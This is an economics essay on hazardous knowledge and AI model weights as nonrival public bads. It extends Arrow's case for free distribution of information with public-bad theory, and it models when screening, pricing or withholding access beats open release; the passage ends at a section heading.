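# Hazardous knowledge and AI capabilities as nonrival public bads

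## Nonrival knowledge, public bads and Arrow's case for free distribution

Unlike most goods, knowledge is nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once without any of them having less of it. The economist Kenneth Arrow used this property to argue for free distribution in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He argued that once someone has discovered something, everyone with a use for it should get it free if telling them costs nothing.

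Some knowledge materially helps its user to do serious harm. Examples include a method for making a poison, knowledge of an unrepaired flaw in widely used software, and a trained AI model that can apply either. Such hazardous capabilities are also nonrival, so a single published copy can serve every attacker who wants it. The result may be a public bad, a harm to which many people are exposed at once, where one person's exposure does not reduce another's. The theories of public bads and of knowledge both apply to hazardous capabilities, although economists developed the first mainly with pollution in mind and the second mainly for inventions that people would welcome.

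### Rivalry and excludability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces the modern definition to Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 described goods that one person can consume without reducing what is left for others. If Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally cannot eat the same grain, but his listening to Bruckner's Ninth Symphony leaves just as much of it for her. A few years later Richard Musgrave proposed a different criterion, excludability. A good is excludable when its holder can, at acceptable cost, keep others from using it. A landowner can do this by fencing a field, but Bob cannot stop his neighbour from seeing by a streetlight that Bob paid for.

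Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of good.

| | Rival | Nonrival |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | Private goods, such as food and clothes | Club goods, such as a film in a cinema |
| Nonexcludable | Common-pool resources, such as fish stocks | Public goods, such as national defence |

In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Paul Romer pointed out that most rival goods are excludable. His exception was a space in a shopping centre's car park, where policing who parks costs more than the space is worth. He argued that rivalry depends only on technology, whereas excludability depends on both technology and the law. Cars, for example, are private goods partly because locks are cheap and the police pursue thieves. Excludability can therefore change while the good stays the same. Radio broadcasts used to be open to anyone with a receiver, but digital technology has since given broadcasters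 ways to shut listeners out.

Ideas are nonrival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which any number of builders can use, from each particular engine, which can drive only one mill at a time. Romer drew a less obvious distinction between a design and a skill. A design for a new product is nonrival, but the ability to add is rival because it belongs to a human body. The person who has it cannot be in two places or solve many problems at once, and training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. A design also needs a physical carrier, such as a sheet of paper or a disk, but Romer treated nonrivalry as an idealisation. His argument requires only that the cost of copying a design be trivial compared with the cost of creating it.

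A trained AI model blurs this distinction somewhat. The model consists of weights, a very large file of numbers that its developer produces through a long and expensive computation. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats the computing power spent on training as a fixed cost that yields a nonrival good, much as research spending yields knowledge. But a trained model can also do things a blueprint can't, such as add, translate and write programs. People can therefore copy some of the abilities that Romer classed with the human body, just as they can copy a design.

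Running a model, by contrast, uses rival resources. While a processor is working on one person's request, it is unavailable for anyone else's, and the electricity it uses is gone. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes inference, the running of a trained model to produce outputs, as an operating expense that recurs throughout the model's life. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training costs level off while the computing done at each use grows a hundredfold. Someone who stole the weights in that future would avoid the cost of training but would still have to pay the larger cost of running the model at scale. It is therefore misleading to call "AI" nonrival without specifying that this applies to the weights and not to the computing needed to run them.

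Whether model weights are excludable depends on where the file is kept. A provider that keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send in requests (hosted access) can refuse or cut off any customer, but only while the file stays there. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, a competitor who obtained a model could reuse, adapt or serve it at negligible marginal cost. A provider that publishes the weights gives up this control deliberately, since anyone may then download, run and modify them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nobody can then roll back all the existing copies or make sure that they all receive safety updates, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that such models "come with no undo button". Release therefore permanently removes excludability, while the weights remain nonrival, as they were before.

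### Why nonrivalry brings increasing returns

Romer built a theory of economic growth on the difference between these two sorts of input. Let X stand for a complete list of the rival inputs to some production process, such as factories and workers, and A for the nonrival ones, such as designs. A manufacturer who wants twice the output can put up a second factory like the first and hire as many workers again. There is no need to pay for a second design. For any multiple λ greater than 1, then,

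F(A, λX) = λF(A, X).

If a better design also raises output, multiplying every input by λ must give more than λ times the output:

F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X).

Economists call this increasing returns to scale. In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte hard disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year, or two trillion bytes of storage. (His text has "trillion megabytes", evidently a slip.) A second factory and another 100 workers double the total to four trillion bytes. If the firm also doubles its design time to 20,000 hours, and this yields a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories can build, output rises to six trillion bytes. Doubling every input, including engineering, then triples the original output.

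The awkward consequence is for markets. Doubling the rival inputs exactly doubles output, so a firm that pays each of those inputs the value of what it adds at the margin has spent its whole revenue:

F(A, X) = X · ∂F/∂X.

Nothing is left over to pay for A. A manufacturer that sold drives at marginal cost could cover the factory and the wages but not the cost of the 10,000 hours spent on the design. Either the firm must have enough market power to charge more than marginal cost, or somebody outside the market, usually a government, must pay for the design.

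This derivation holds even if the output is something people don't want. If F measured damage, a method that many attackers could use would take the place of the disk design in the formula.

### Arrow's argument, step by step

The market power that pays for a design also restricts its use, and Arrow had already analysed that conflict. Writing from the RAND Corporation, he defined invention broadly as the production of knowledge and asked how far perfect competition leads to a Pareto optimum, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. He considered two problems. The first is how much new knowledge an economy produces, and he expected private enterprise to invest too little in producing it. The second is how well an economy uses the knowledge it already has. His case for free distribution addresses the second problem, and quoting it without the first makes him sound more hostile to patents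 than he was.

Arrow began by observing that information has economic value, in that people who have it can make greater profits than they could without it. Passing it on often costs very little. Efficiency requires a price equal to the cost of supplying one more user, so if that cost is zero, the information should be free to everyone who can use it.

Information is also indivisible. A manufacturer needs the same knowledge of a process whether the factory makes ten units or ten thousand, so more use adds no cost for the knowledge's owner to recover by charging for it. The owner is "to some small extent", in Arrow's phrase, a monopolist and will try to profit from that position.

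Without legal protection, an inventor will find it hard to sell information, because the first buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and undersell him. He can keep it secret and use it only in his own business, but that is socially inefficient, and others might have exploited it better than he can. Patents and similar rights let him charge for the information, but some people who could have used it without making anyone worse off then go without. Arrow saw this underuse as inherent in property rights, because they reward the inventor by restricting use, so the better they work as a reward, the more underuse they cause.

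An example with invented figures shows the size of the loss. Five firms could use a new process, which is worth $100,000 to the first, $80,000 to the second, $60,000 to the third, $40,000 to the fourth and $20,000 to the fifth. Telling a firm about the process costs nothing, but the owner must charge them all the same price.

| Price | Firms that buy | Owner's revenue | Gain kept by buyers | Value lost |
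|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| 40 | 4 | 160 | 120 | 20 |
| 60 | 3 | 180 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 2 | 160 | 20 | 120 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 200 |

The owner does best at a price of 60. Three firms buy, and $180,000 passes from them to him. That payment is a transfer and not a loss, since what the buyers give up he receives. The loss is the $60,000 that the fourth and fifth firms would have gained, a fifth of everything the process could have yielded, and nobody receives it. (An owner who could charge each firm exactly what the process was worth to it would avoid the waste and keep the full $300,000, but he would have to know five private valuations, and buyers have no reason to reveal them.)

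Arrow argued that a buyer cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it without paying. He also thought that no law could make information thoroughly appropriable, his word for something whose owner can capture its value. Using information productively tends to reveal it, and employees who change firms take it with them. It is also hard to separate one item of information from another. Suppose that elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that property is using the discovery. So is another inventor who is prompted by the news to test chemically related metals, and strictly, the users of whatever he finds should pay something for the original discovery too. A patent law that tried to account for all these payments would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle".

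All of this makes it harder for inventors to get paid, but it also helps people use existing knowledge, which matters most here. When the task is to distribute existing information and transmission costs nothing, the difficulties of appropriation are, Arrow wrote, "an advantage". Leaks push the price down towards zero, where it ought to be. In the example, a disloyal employee who told the fourth and fifth firms about the process would have created $60,000 of value.

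In an ideal socialist economy, Arrow wrote, inventors would still be rewarded, but the reward would be entirely separate from any charge to users. For real economies, he similarly recommended that governments and other bodies outside the profit system finance research.

### What the argument needs

Arrow stated explicitly, more than once, that his case for free distribution assumes costless transmission. When transmission is costly, information should be priced at the marginal cost of transmitting it. If explaining the process took $30,000 of an engineer's time per firm, the fifth firm, to which it is worth $20,000, should go without it. Arrow was also explicit that his claim applies to information that already exists and sets aside how it came to be produced.

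The argument also relies on two unstated premises. The first is that no use of the information has negative social value, so another user can add to the total or leave it unchanged, but never reduce it. The second is that the information's value to its user equals the value of that use to society. In the example, the $300,000 is the sum of five private gains. Calling it the value of the process to society assumes that no one outside the five firms gained or lost anything.

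The assumption that no use does harm is easily confused with the assumption that private and social value match, but the two have different roles. If transmission costs nothing and no use does harm, no positive price can improve on free distribution, whatever the private valuations. Matching values are needed to measure the loss from charging, since only then does a firm's willingness to pay show how much society forgoes when the price excludes that firm. Private and social value can differ without any sinister use. A tip about tomorrow's share prices may be worth a fortune to the person who trades on it, but most of that gain comes from other traders' losses. If private and social value always matched, nobody would choose a harmful use, because a harmful use is one in which someone gains from an act that makes others lose more.

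Arrow's paper never discusses harms from the spread of knowledge, although it deals at some length with defence contracts. The comment by his RAND colleague C. J. Hitch, printed directly after it, mentions the Atlas and Titan missile programmes. Both men treat weapons research as a problem of incentives and risk-sharing between a government and its contractors, and neither considers what might follow if the resulting knowledge spread.

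Arrow's framework has a place for the missing case, so it would be unfair to call the omission an error. On his first page he lists three classical reasons why competition may fail to reach an optimum: indivisibilities, inappropriability and uncertainty. He adds that economists have studied inappropriability as a divergence between social and private benefit "(or cost)". The rest of the paper covers the benefits that an inventor confers on others and cannot charge for. The costs that a user of information imposes on others and does not bear belong to the same category. Including them completes his analysis and may reverse the recommendation he based on benefits alone.

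### Public bads and the summation rule

Economists have a developed theory of costs that fall on many people at once, and it starts from the theory of public goods with a change of sign. For a private good, efficiency compares one buyer's willingness to pay with the cost. For a public good it compares the cost with everybody's willingness to pay added together, because everybody gets the same unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Bob and Sally, each of whom would give up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. Neither would build it alone. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth having. Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter by the economist James Buchanan, gives the general condition, which economists credit to Samuelson: the summed marginal rates of substitution between the public good and some private good must equal marginal cost. A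 marginal rate of substitution is the amount of the private good, in practice money, that a person would give up for a little more of the public one. For n people,

MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = MC.

Buchanan remarks in passing that the "enjoyment" of a public good may be positive or negative, and the negative case is the public bad. Cropper and Oates (1992), in *Environmental Economics*, set out the standard treatment of pollution in these terms. Waste emissions help a firm to produce, since cutting them would divert labour and equipment from other work. They also harm households and other firms. Emissions are at their efficient level when the benefit of the last unit to the polluter equals the sum of the marginal damages (MD) that it does to everyone:

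marginal benefit to the polluter = MD₁ + MD₂ + … + MDₙ.

Suppose that a factory saves $50 by emitting one more tonne of smoke, and that each of its 1,000 neighbours would pay ten cents to avoid it. The neighbours' combined loss is $100, so the factory should not emit the tonne. If the air is free to use, it will do so anyway, because a competitive firm keeps polluting until another unit brings it no benefit. The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the firm for each unit of emissions an amount equal to the total damage that unit does to everyone affected.

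The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were free, the neighbours would pay the factory to stop. Cropper and Oates think this has limited relevance to most serious pollution, because too many people would have to reach an agreement. They add that efficiency does not require the polluter to compensate the victims and, where victims can protect themselves, rules out any compensation except lump sums unconnected to the damage. A household that was fully compensated for bad air would have no reason to fit a filter or move further away.

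Economists disagreed for a time about how far victims share the same harm. In their 1975 book on environmental policy, William Baumol and Wallace Oates divided externalities into two types. An undepletable externality, such as smog, leaves just as much for everyone else however much one person consumes, while a depletable one is used up as people consume it. They doubted that depletable harms existed in practice, but argued that the distinction mattered for policy because a depletable harm would require paying the victim as well as charging the polluter.

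Freeman (1984), in *Depletable Externalities and Pigouvian Taxation*, used acid deposition to show that Baumol and Oates were wrong to make compensation depend on depletability. Acid deposition is depletable because sulphur that falls on one person's land cannot fall on another's. But the landowner cannot control how much arrives, so paying him for each pound received would not change what he does. Baumol and Oates had reached their result by letting the people in their model choose how much of the harm to accept, which contradicted their own definition of an externality as something that others decide. Freeman argued that whether efficiency calls for compensation depends on whether victims can control the amount they receive without cost. He distinguished such control from costly protection, such as insulating a house against aircraft noise or liming a garden against acid rain, which changes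 how much damage a given amount does but not the pricing rule.

With Freeman's correction, then, the tax on either kind of harm should charge the polluter for the damage added up over all victims, but that sum can be much larger when the harm is undepletable. Let dⱼ be the damage that one unit does to person j if it reaches them, and aⱼ the share of each emitted unit that does reach them. The total damage per unit emitted is a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ. For a depletable harm the shares add up to one, while for an undepletable harm every share equals one. If 1,000 households each lose $1 for every unit that reaches them, a unit of the depletable pollutant does $1 of damage in total and a unit of the undepletable one does $1,000.

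### Nonrival in being suffered, nonrival in being used

Smog and a dangerous recipe are both nonrival, but in different senses, and anyone who applies the theory of pollution to knowledge has to distinguish between those senses.

Plott and Meyer (1975), in *The Technology of Public Goods, Externalities, and the Exclusion Principle*, offer terms for the difference. They distinguish the amount of a thing available to a person, the amount the person appropriates, and the amount the person consumes. In a shop, the whole inventory is available, and a customer appropriates one pair of shoes. With smog, the first two amounts are the same, because people get whatever is in the air over their houses whether they want it or not. Plott and Meyer call this forced appropriation. The resident also can't get rid of the smog without cost, which they call nonrejectability. They observe that external harms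 could never be a problem if people could reject everything unwanted at no cost.

A recipe for a poison in a public library easily passes that test. Every reader has access to it, but almost all leave it unread, and those who read it can forget about it. It is like an uncrowded public park, which anyone may enter and nobody has to. The recipe is nonrival because one person's use of it leaves it complete for the next. The danger arises when a reader uses it against people who never opened the book. Like Freeman's landowner under the sulphur, they cannot choose how much of that danger they are exposed to.

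Smog affects one group, the residents, and is nonrival because they all breathe it together. The recipe involves two groups. Its users choose to take it up, and each person's use leaves no less for the others. The people those users might attack all share a risk that they did not choose. This risk is the public bad, and the recipe is a nonrival input to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a risk that arises from the spread of true information an information hazard.

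Exposure to a public bad is usually unequal. Buchanan's example in Econlib's chapter is a fire station, whose services are equally available to a whole town, although the houses next door get better protection than those at the edge. Similarly, a published flaw in a brand of lock threatens everybody who owns one, but some owners live nearer to burglars. The risk may also be partly depletable. A burglar can't rob two houses at once, so a burglary next door gives some temporary relief, whereas a neighbour's contagious disease gives none. Freeman's version of the summation rule covers both cases. The shares add up to one for a single burglar on a single night, while for an epidemic everyone's share is much closer to full weight. The shares don't account for the number of burglars, which publishing the flaw may increase.

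Exclusion also means something different for would-be users and potential victims. Plott and Meyer describe a television station that controls a scrambler on every set. Any number of people can watch a programme without using it up, yet the station can cut off any one of them. The holder of a hazardous capability can likewise keep would-be users out before release, but once they have access, nobody can exclude the potential victims from the risk. A factory stops adding to the smog the day it shuts down its furnaces, whereas a nonrival product, as Romer wrote of scientific laws and blueprints, outlives the person who made it, so the exposure can last as long as the recipe still works.

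## When harmful uses reverse the case for free distribution

In Arrow's analysis, the efficient price of information is the cost of telling one more person. If that person might use it to hurt others, the cost also includes the expected harm.

Let vᵢ be what person i gains from using a capability, and hᵢ the expected harm that i's use does to other people, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Like the damage from a tonne of smoke, hᵢ is a sum over everybody at risk. With c for the cost of telling person i, the efficient price is

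pᵢ = c + hᵢ.

Arrow's rule is the special case in which hᵢ is zero for everyone. If copying is also free, c is zero and a harmless user should pay nothing.

In practice, the holder of a capability has to decide whom to serve. The holder could in principle charge each user this personal price and let them choose whether to pay, but someone planning a poisoning will not reveal the plan, and few attackers could pay for the damage they do.

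### Release as an all-or-nothing choice

Suppose first that the holder knows what every applicant intends and can turn anyone away. With such perfect exclusion, the best policy is to give the capability free to everyone for whom vᵢ exceeds hᵢ and to refuse everyone else. Some recipients may still do a little harm. For example, a security consultant should have a software tool if she gains $10,000 from it and her accidents with it cost outsiders $500 on average.

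Without exclusion, the holder has only two options. Withholding gives the capability to nobody, and release gives it to everybody who wants it, including people whose hᵢ is far larger than their vᵢ. Publishing an AI model's weights is a choice of this kind, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people can run the copies outside monitored environments, where misuse is harder to prevent or trace. Release is then better than withholding only if

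v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ > h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ,

where n is the number of people who would use the capability. Both sides measure changes from what would happen without the release, so an attacker who already has an adequate substitute adds nothing to the right-hand side.

A few attackers can make free release do more harm than good. In an invented example, a capability has 1,000,000 legitimate users, who gain $100 each, and 100 attackers, who each cause $2 million of expected harm. The benefit is $100 million and the harm is $200 million, so free release loses $100 million. Excluding all the attackers and no one else would turn that loss into a $100 million gain. Each attacker cancels the gains of 20,000 legitimate users, so 50 attackers would cancel the whole benefit. With 100 attackers, release would break even if each caused $1 million of expected harm.

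These figures exclude what the attackers gain. The standard analysis of pollution counts what the polluter saves, so applying it strictly would mean counting what a thief steals, which could change the answer. If each attacker stole $1 million and destroyed another $1 million, counting the stolen money as a gain would add $100 million and raise the net benefit of free release to zero. The example sets attackers' gains at zero because a society that forbids theft has little reason to treat the proceeds as a benefit. Economists who prefer to count them can subtract the stolen money from the harm. The choice hardly matters for an attack meant to kill people, because the attacker gains far less than the victims lose.

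### Partial and full reversal

Screening is imperfect in practice. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that the same request to an AI model can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why, and proposes that providers verify their users. It also warns that verification could shut out legitimate researchers if it relies on certificates they can't obtain in their countries.

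Suppose a screen turns away 90% of the attackers and 10% of the legitimate users. The remaining 900,000 legitimate users gain $90 million, and the ten attackers who get through do $20 million of harm. The net gain is $70 million, which is $30 million less than under perfect exclusion but $170 million better than under free release. Running the screen would use up the entire gain if it cost $70 per applicant.

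The general formula is short. Let n now stand for the number of legitimate users, each gaining v, and m for the number of attackers, each doing harm h. If a screen turns away a share a of the attackers and a share b of the legitimate users, then

net value = (1 − b)nv − (1 − a)mh.

Screening beats free release when the harm it prevents exceeds the benefit it blocks:

a·mh > b·nv.

It beats withholding when the benefit that still gets through exceeds the harm that still gets through:

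(1 − b)nv > (1 − a)mh.

In the example, screening is better than free release once each attacker does more than about $111,000 of harm, and better than withholding until that harm reaches $9 million. The table gives the net value of each policy in millions of dollars, ignoring the cost of screening.

| Harm per attacker | Free release | Screened access | Withholding | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
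| $100,000 | 90 | 89 | 0 | Free release |
| $500,000 | 50 | 85 | 0 | Screened access |
| $1 million | 0 | 80 | 0 | Screened access |
| $2 million | −100 | 70 | 0 | Screened access |
| $10 million | −900 | −10 | 0 | Withholding |

Between $111,000 and $9 million, Arrow's conclusion partly reverses, and the holder should refuse people who look dangerous but keep serving everyone else for free. Above $9 million, it reverses fully, and the holder should give the capability to nobody, even though nearly everyone who wants it is harmless. If screening is impossible, the full reversal begins at $1 million.

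In the $500,000 row, screening would be worth $35 million more than free release, even though free release passes the inequality in the previous section. Free release is worth $50 million there, so a developer could truthfully say that its benefits exceed its harms.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only some users access to its AI model Mythos, saying that the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*).

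*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) provides a formal counterpart to full reversal. It models a firm that chooses how much AI to deploy and how much to spend on defence. A breach costs outsiders e dollars for every dollar it costs the firm. A social planner who counts the outsiders' losses therefore behaves like a firm whose own losses are 1 + e times as severe. The planner never deploys more AI than the firm would, and sometimes deploys none where the firm would deploy some.

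### Weighing misuse against legitimate use

The comparison between harm prevented and benefit blocked was already present in an early paper on AI policy. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, observed that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones, and they named this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They suggested estimating it by multiplying two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is the share of misuse that a restriction catches divided by the share of legitimate use that it catches by mistake, adjusted for how strongly it affects each. (In words, they define this second ratio the other way up, but their equation has it this way round and their argument needs it so.)

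In the notation above, and for a screen that either admits people or refuses them, the product is

(mh / nv) × (a / b).

The condition for screening to beat free release is that this product exceeds 1. In the example it is 2 × 9 = 18.

A screen can score highly even when the holder should withhold access entirely. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI classifier for recognising AI-written text that had a true positive rate of 26% and a false positive rate of 9%. It sorted texts rather than people, but its error rates give an idea of how a weak screen would perform. A screen with those rates would turn away 26% of the attackers and 9% of the legitimate users. It would score about 5.8 and cut the loss from $100 million to $57 million, while withholding access would lose nothing.

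Anderljung and Hazell regard restrictions on capabilities as blunt because they act so long before any harm occurs. If someone asks an AI model how to break into a network, the developer often can't tell whether the person is a criminal or a professional looking for weaknesses to repair. Societies mostly deal with deliberate harm later, by limiting the damage or punishing whoever did it. When these later remedies work well, they reduce h in the inequality. Anderljung and Hazell mention an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in stopping it. With protection that good, free release may pass the test without any screening.

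They therefore favour restricting a capability when later remedies are weak. Their example is nuclear weapons. Governments try to limit who acquires these weapons because they are hard to defend against and no state wants to deter their use by threatening retaliation that might escalate.

They also look for large harms. If a system does more harm than good, they write, a restriction that destroys its entire value is "a blessing, not a curse". Their example is DeepNude, an application for removing the clothes from people in photographs, where the case for free distribution is fully reversed. Drug discovery software, by contrast, may do far more good than harm and still be able to design new toxins. The severity of that misuse justifies spending more on a precise restriction, such as a hosted service that refuses to output highly toxic compounds but lets researchers working on countermeasures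 apply for approval.

Their remaining condition is that the restriction should barely affect legitimate users. Restrictions on writing spear phishing messages, which are fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim, fail this condition because they would also stop a model from writing ordinary marketing emails, which look very similar. Anderljung and Hazell think the most effective protection may be to filter incoming mail better and have the developer log suspicious requests so that someone can investigate them.

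### Why nonrivalry alone reverses nothing

It is tempting to blame the danger on copying, since one published copy can serve every attacker in the world. But the same copy can also serve every harmless user. If both populations in the example double, 2,000,000 legitimate users gain $200 million and 200 attackers do $400 million of harm. Free release now loses $200 million where it used to lose $100 million. If each attacker did only $500,000 of harm, doubling both populations would turn a gain of $50 million into a gain of $100 million. For any multiple k,

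net value of release = k(nv − mh),

and the sign does not depend on k. Nonrivalry enlarges the result, whichever way it goes.

Whether free distribution is beneficial or harmful overall depends on the average net value per user, which is about −$100 in the example. A rival good with the same mix of buyers would do the same average damage per unit, but there would be fewer units.

A capability's average value across its users can change as it spreads, because later users may differ from earlier ones. *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that a convenient interface can make an AI model more accessible to malicious people with few computer skills. A tool might therefore have a positive average value while only specialists can operate it and a negative one once it becomes easier to use.

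Benefits may also level off while harm does not. Suppose that each attacker does $500,000 of harm and that every million legitimate users bring 100 attackers with them. The first million users gain $100 each, the second million $20 each and the third million $10 each. The net value is $50 million after the first million users, $20 million after the second and −$20 million after the third. Something like this could happen with a research method, since the tenth laboratory to find the same cure adds little, whereas a tenth poisoning has new victims. Nonrivalry does matter in this case, because nothing about a published file stops it from spreading beyond the first million. (The figures keep harm proportional to the number of attackers, though it may grow faster or more slowly than that.)

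Net value also turns negative when exclusion fails. The capability in the main example is worth $70 million behind the 90% screen and −$100 million once someone posts the file publicly, even though the gain or harm from each user stays the same. Because a file is nonrival, a thief who copies it can supply every attacker, whereas a thief who steals a crate of explosives can supply only as many as the crate allows.

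A holder who does not know what mix of users to expect has a reason to start small and watch what happens. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, which models the adoption of technologies that people might misuse, finds that adoption should be gradual when society can learn about the risks over time. A provider of hosted access can admit more users gradually as evidence comes in, but a developer who publishes the weights cannot expand access in stages.

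### Price as a filter

Charging everyone the same price for access may not reduce the number of attackers. It excludes the people willing to pay least, and willingness to pay reflects vᵢ, not hᵢ.

Suppose that half of the legitimate users in the example gain $50 each and the other half gain $150, so the average is still $100. At a price of $150, the 500,000 users who gain $50 drop out, and their $25 million of benefit is lost. The other users' payments are only a transfer to the seller, so they don't add to the loss. All 100 attackers stay if each expects to make more than $150 from an attack. The price therefore increases the total loss from $100 million to $125 million. To deter an attacker who hopes to steal $1 million, the seller would have to charge more than $1 million, which no legitimate user would pay.

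In *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, Plott criticized economists' proposals to tax a factory's product when the harm came from its smoke. He called this fundamentally incorrect except under rather restrictive conditions. Charging for access to a capability resembles taxing the product, since the harm comes from the attack and not from access itself. A fine for the attack would target the harm directly, but it works only if the attacker is caught and can pay.

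A fee can deter harmful use when each use earns the user very little. Anderljung and Hazell note that Twitter began charging a monthly fee for automated access, which it said was partly to cut off bots. For a spammer who runs thousands of accounts and makes a few cents from each, even a small charge per account could exceed the earnings. An attacker who needs one copy of a method would pay only once.

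Like a price, the cost of running a model can exclude users who lack money, even if their purposes are harmless. *Beyond Release* points out that an open-weight model may need so much computing power that many researchers cannot use it. A well-funded criminal group might be better able to run it than a university department.

Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, propose a different charge, a global tax based on how much an AI product could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. They intend it partly to encourage developers to add safety features or restrict public access to the most dangerous models. The tax does not require sorting users, because it acts on the developer's decision about release. In the example, the tax would be $200 million for free release and $20 million for screened access. A developer who could collect everything the legitimate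 users gain would then earn $70 million by screening and lose $100 million by releasing freely, so private and social incentives would align. Setting the tax would require measuring the risks, and Pan and Cheng concede that nobody fully understands them yet and that it may not be possible to put a definite number on them.

### Patents as a filter

A patent is an even worse filter, because to get one the inventor must publish a description that would let a skilled reader reproduce the invention. If the invention were a hazardous capability, attackers could read the description and ignore the patent. Law-abiding users would have to pay for a licence or go without, so all of the underuse that worried Arrow would fall on harmless people.

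Governments can use a secrecy order to prevent the publication of a patent application. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that governments might consider such orders in extreme cases, for insights into AI development that could do severe harm if they spread widely. The protection then comes entirely from secrecy rather than from the patent.

### Can a monopolist's underuse offset the harm?

A more sophisticated argument for letting a profit-seeking owner restrict access starts from what economists call a second-best situation, in which one market failure is already present and correcting another alone may make matters worse. James Buchanan applied this idea to pollution in 1969. A monopolist sells less than competing firms would, so a polluting monopolist may already produce no more than is good for society, and a tax equal to the full damage may reduce welfare.

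A small example illustrates his point. A product costs $20 to make, each unit does $40 of damage to the neighbours, and buyers will pay 100 − Q dollars for the last of Q units. Competing firms would sell 80 units, and the damage would exactly cancel the gains from trade. The efficient output is 40, where the last buyer's $60 just covers the production cost and the damage. A monopolist sets marginal revenue, 100 − 2Q, equal to the $20 production cost, and so also sells 40 units. The monopolist ignores the damage to the neighbours, but its output is still efficient, with a net value of $800. A tax of $40 per unit would cut the monopolist's output to 20 and the net value to $600.

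This works because every unit does the same damage. The lecture notes *Non competitive output markets* assume this in their model of a polluting monopolist, where emissions are a fixed multiple of output. It therefore doesn't matter which customers go without, since each unsold unit prevents the same amount of emissions.

A hazardous capability is different, because 100 of its 1,000,100 users do all the harm. When half of the legitimate users gain $50 and half gain $150, a monopolist who must charge a single price earns about $50 million by charging $50 and about $75 million by charging $150. The monopolist will therefore charge $150, the price that increased the loss from $100 million to $125 million. If all the legitimate users gain $100, the monopolist will charge $100 and exclude nobody, which leaves the loss unchanged. Monopoly makes up for the harm only if the users who gain least are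 also the most dangerous, as they may be with spam.

A monopolist who keeps an AI model on private computers can refuse to serve suspicious customers. This may prevent a great deal of harm, but the benefit comes from control of the model file, not from the high price. A charity that offered the same hosted access for free could refuse the same people.

### Models of openness, with and without harm

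Some recent economic models of AI still treat openness much as Arrow treated information. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) compares an unregulated market with a rule that forces the leading developer to be fully open. In one calibration, the rule raises welfare from about 60 units to about 194. This measure of welfare adds profits and consumer surplus but does not subtract harm from misuse. With that harm included, the rule would be better than no regulation only if it caused less than about 133 units of additional harm.

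*Beyond Private or Public* (2025) subtracts harmful spillovers in its definition of welfare. It argues that markets exclude more users than they should, because exclusion raises prices and cuts off beneficial spillovers, but it omits that exclusion also cuts off harmful ones. In the worked example, the 90% screen blocks $10 million of benefit and prevents $180 million of harm, so a market that excluded no one would exclude too few people. The paper's conclusion holds for capabilities whose spillovers are mostly good.

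In models that give harm its own term, the best release policy depends on the inputs. The welfare model of Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, has separate terms for the casual misuse that safeguards deter and the friction they cause legitimate users, which correspond roughly to a and b above. Each of its four release policies is best for some input values. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank and an attacker who are both searching for flaws in the bank's software. Withholding the AI model, giving the bank early access, or releasing it immediately can each be optimal. The case for keeping the bank's exclusive access short is stronger when wide availability is more valuable.

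## How harm grows when many attackers share one capability

A stolen crate of grenades runs out, but any number of attackers can use the same stolen method for breaking into a common type of computer. If K is the number of grenades and N is the number of people who will each attack once, the grenades permit min(K, N) attacks and the method permits N. With 100 grenades and 50 attackers, either one permits 50 attacks. With 1,000 attackers, the grenades permit 100 attacks and the method permits 1,000. If police recover 60 of the grenades, at most 40 attacks are possible, but if they delete one attacker's copy of the method, they stop only that attacker.

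N is the number of people who can and will attack. It may be far smaller than the number who have read the method, since most attacks also take materials, skill or money. Harm does not necessarily rise in proportion to N.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that each attacker tries once and succeeds with probability p, and that one attacker's luck has no bearing on another's. Each fails with probability 1 − p, so all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

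1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attacker's chance of success, p, is 0.001, ten attackers have about a 1% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attackers have about a 63% chance. Limiting the number of copies greatly reduces this risk. If those 1,000 attackers had to share 100 single-use devices with the same p, only 100 could try, and the chance would be under 10%.

If each of N attackers succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is close to Np for small groups, so doubling the number of attackers nearly doubles it. The chance levels off as the group grows because it cannot exceed 1. When p is 0.001, the first attacker adds 0.1 percentage points and the 1,001st adds less than 0.04. The expected number of successes, Np, keeps rising in proportion to N, from 1 with 1,000 attackers to 10 with 10,000.

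### When attackers fail together

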